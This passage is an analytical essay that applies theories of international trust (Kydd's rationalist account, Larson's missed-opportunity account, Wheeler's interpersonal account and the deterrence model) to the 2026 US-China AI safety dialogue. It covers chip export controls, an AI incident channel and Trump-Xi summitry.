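Under Kydd's theory, the H200 offer should have done very little to increase China's trust in the United States. A greedy United States might also sell its second-best chips, to earn money and keep Chinese companies dependent. Selling its best chips would be much stronger evidence of good intentions, but a security-seeking United States would be afraid to do that.

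American analysts disagree about whether chips belong in the safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep them out. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who favours tighter export controls and thinks they would not prevent cooperation on safety. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the consultant Paul Triolo warns that a strategy of denying China technology will make technical talks harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Keeping chips out probably makes the talks easier to sustain, but it also removes one of the few concessions large enough for either side to learn much about the other.

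### What would tell the accounts apart

The predictions in the table are inferences from the theories, not forecasts by Kydd, Larson or Wheeler. The last column adds the deterrence model.

| Event | Rationalist account | Missed-opportunity account | Interpersonal account | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One side lets the other inspect its largest AI data centres** | Trust rises, because a state seeking dominance would avoid this | The other side suspects a trick, and trust barely changes | Trust rises if the leaders have bonded | The other side uses what it learns and gives nothing back |
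| **Washington allows sales of its best chips** | Chinese trust rises, because the sale costs America part of its lead | Beijing looks for a hidden motive, such as keeping China dependent | Xi takes it as goodwill if he trusts Trump | Beijing uses the chips to catch up and asks for more |
| **One side hedges less** | This follows acts that a greedy state would avoid | This follows a long, consistent run of concessions | This follows good meetings, even without new concessions | This is a mistake, and the rival exploits it |
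| **A new American president takes office** | Trust mostly survives, because the evidence is the same | Trust falls if the new president is more suspicious | Trust falls until the new leaders have met | Agreements last only while breaking them is dangerous |

Disclosure about data centres would best test the rationalist account against the missed-opportunity account, provided that it was hard to fake. A government could open its commercial sites and hide a military one. The rival would then be right to remain suspicious, and its suspicion would not support Larson's missed-opportunity account. The test would be fairer if the rival had said beforehand which sites it needed to see, much as Eisenhower named an Austrian treaty in 1953 as a way for the Soviets to show good faith.

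A decline in hedging would help decide between the accounts only if historians could establish what came before it. Suppose Washington relaxed its rules on rented computing power a month after a friendly summit and a week after China opened a data centre. Kydd's and Wheeler's accounts could both explain that decision. At present the two governments are hedging more, as the United States introduces new controls and China pushes to make its own chips.

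### Promises that cost little

The rationalist account predicts that the promises of 2024–2026 raised trust very little, because almost any government would have made them. Even a state that wants to dominate the world does not want a machine to start a nuclear war. If every security-seeking government and 95 per cent of greedy ones would affirm human control over nuclear weapons, the affirmation raises trust only from 0.30 to 0.31. It also leaves open how much AI may advise the humans. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead.

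Many of the analysts closest to the talks don't expect the talks to produce trust either. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker, Edelman, describes the US–China dialogue as taking place in a context of mutual interest without mutual trust. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to share methods without bargaining, so that neither makes its own safety measures depend on the other's. They think this might gradually restore a minimum of trust. Teng, a commentator quoted by China Daily, takes a similar view and cites US–Soviet cooperation on nuclear risks. He says that "cooperation is not a concession" but a form of self-protection.

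Good AI safety practice at home, like Gorbachev's domestic reforms, is safe to adopt whatever the rival does. But it would also suit a greedy state, which would want reliable AI as much as any other state, whereas Gorbachev's reforms would not have suited one. It should therefore reassure a rival about accidents more than about motives.

Using the incident channel could be more informative than creating it. A government that reports a serious failure of its own AI exposes a weakness and perhaps a capability. Suppose a security-seeking state would report half of its serious incidents and a greedy one 15 per cent. A single report would raise trust from 0.30 to about 0.59. Silence is harder to interpret because the other side doesn't know whether anything went wrong, especially when nobody has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would justify using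 the channel, and public statements don't specify who would staff it.

The channel would matter most if a runaway AI system in one country attacked computers in the other. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, warns that a malfunction could look like a deliberate attack, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But a government that had attacked deliberately could also use the channel to blame a malfunction. Suppose American officials think an attack from China is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. If Beijing would apologise in 90 per cent of accidents and 70 per cent of deliberate attacks, an apology raises the chance of an accident only from 50 to 56 per cent. A warning sent before the damage began would be much more convincing, because sending one would undermine a deliberate attack.

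### Who needed the talks more?

Larson's theory predicts that each side will explain the other's offers as tricks or signs of weakness. Some of the public commentary fits this closely. The Fudan analysts quote Bessent as saying that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and report his view that this lead was also why China wanted to discuss guardrails. Chinese state media and commentators gave nearly the reverse explanation. According to Asia Times (2026), they claimed that Washington sought an AI summit because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. If each side attributes the other's willingness to talk to weakness, neither learns much from that willingness.

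However, public boasting is poor evidence of private belief. Bessent had to satisfy American critics, and Chinese state media have their own audience. Both governments also accepted the dialogue and the channel, which is more cooperation than a strong version of Larson's account predicts.

Some of the suspicion has a basis in what officials have said. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but she says China would not accept risk frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Bessent had given grounds for that objection when he talked of putting American "best practices" and "values" into AI models and spreading them around the world. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly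 for competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult. Better information about motives would not remove that conflict of interest.

Trump's refusal of stronger guardrails is a doubtful example of a missed opportunity. He argues for unfettered development to keep the American edge, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he again opposed global rules that could constrain AI at Shenzhen. If he would prefer no rules even with a trustworthy China, Larson's definition of a missed opportunity does not apply. Her account would fit better if he wanted limits but assumed that China would cheat.

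A written list of incidents that each side must report would make a better test. Both governments have said they want the channel, and a list would help it work. If they fail to agree on one because each suspects the other of wanting the reports for spying, that would be good evidence for Larson's account.

### Would a rival exploit restraint?

American officials who distrust China think it already exploits what it can get. Before the Beijing summit, the White House accused foreign actors, mainly based in China, in a memorandum of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said after the summit that it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could reverse-engineer it and leap ahead. The deterrence model predicts that each American concession will bring more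 copying and larger demands.

China's response to the H200 offer is mild evidence against this. A rival trying to grab every advantage might have bought all the chips it could, but in November Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders". Still, Beijing may have judged that buying them would slow its own chip industry, so its restraint could have come from long-term ambition as easily as from fear.

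Chinese hardliners can use the deterrence model too. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Less than two months later, Washington tightened them. A hardliner could argue that Xi's courtesy had only encouraged American pressure. The argument would be stronger if China had first made a real concession on AI, but none of the agreements required one. Asia Times found that Chinese commentators already expected more controls and thought these would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The spiral model predicts the same response from a frightened China, so the response alone doesn't show which model is right.

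The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) describes an American policy that suits this uncertainty. The paper predicts that future meetings will manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts. Such tests are useful only when a greedy China would fail them. China could attend meetings for years, for example, without revealing anything about its aims.

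### Friendship and the next president

Trump and Xi have had more chances to build a personal relationship than most rivals. After the Beijing summit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described relations as "anchored by presidential engagement" and counted two meetings, five phone calls and many letters since Trump returned to office. Two more summits followed, and the leaders plan to meet again in Miami in December. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also describes a brief hug and Trump's praise for "my friend".

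These are public gestures, like Trump's compliments to Kim Jong Un. Wheeler's theory requires more, including that each leader understands to some degree that his own side looks threatening. Neither has said publicly that his own country's AI programme gives the other good reason for fear.

The chip restrictions are a small test of whether meetings have changed how Xi interprets American conduct. He gave Trump the airport welcome within days of the restrictions' announcement. Perhaps he blamed other officials and still trusted Trump, much as Gorbachev blamed hawks in Washington after Reykjavik. But Xi also had practical reasons to be polite. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and the two countries had not completed their tariff cuts. At the same meeting, he warned of serious turmoil in relations if the United States mishandled Taiwan. The public record suggests that he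 was still calculating, though only private records could confirm it.

Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Even if he is right, his term ends in January 2029. Congress could also limit what he can deliver before then. His party lost seats in the November midterm elections, and a House committee has already advanced a bill to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, suggests starting with easier subjects such as farm trade to build mutual trust. Kydd's theory gives less reason for optimism, because cooperation on farm trade reveals little about what either government would do with a decisive lead in AI.

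The Geneva dialogue on AI lapsed after Biden left office, although the dangers it was meant to address remained. His understanding with Xi on nuclear weapons seems to have lasted better, and in May 2026 the Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao still treated it as a consensus to build on. If that pattern holds, a pledge to keep humans in military decisions might survive Trump's departure more easily than the incident channel, which needs officials in both capitals who are willing to answer it. Each government can honour the pledge alone and has its own reasons to do so, so the pledge's survival would be poor evidence that either trusts the other.
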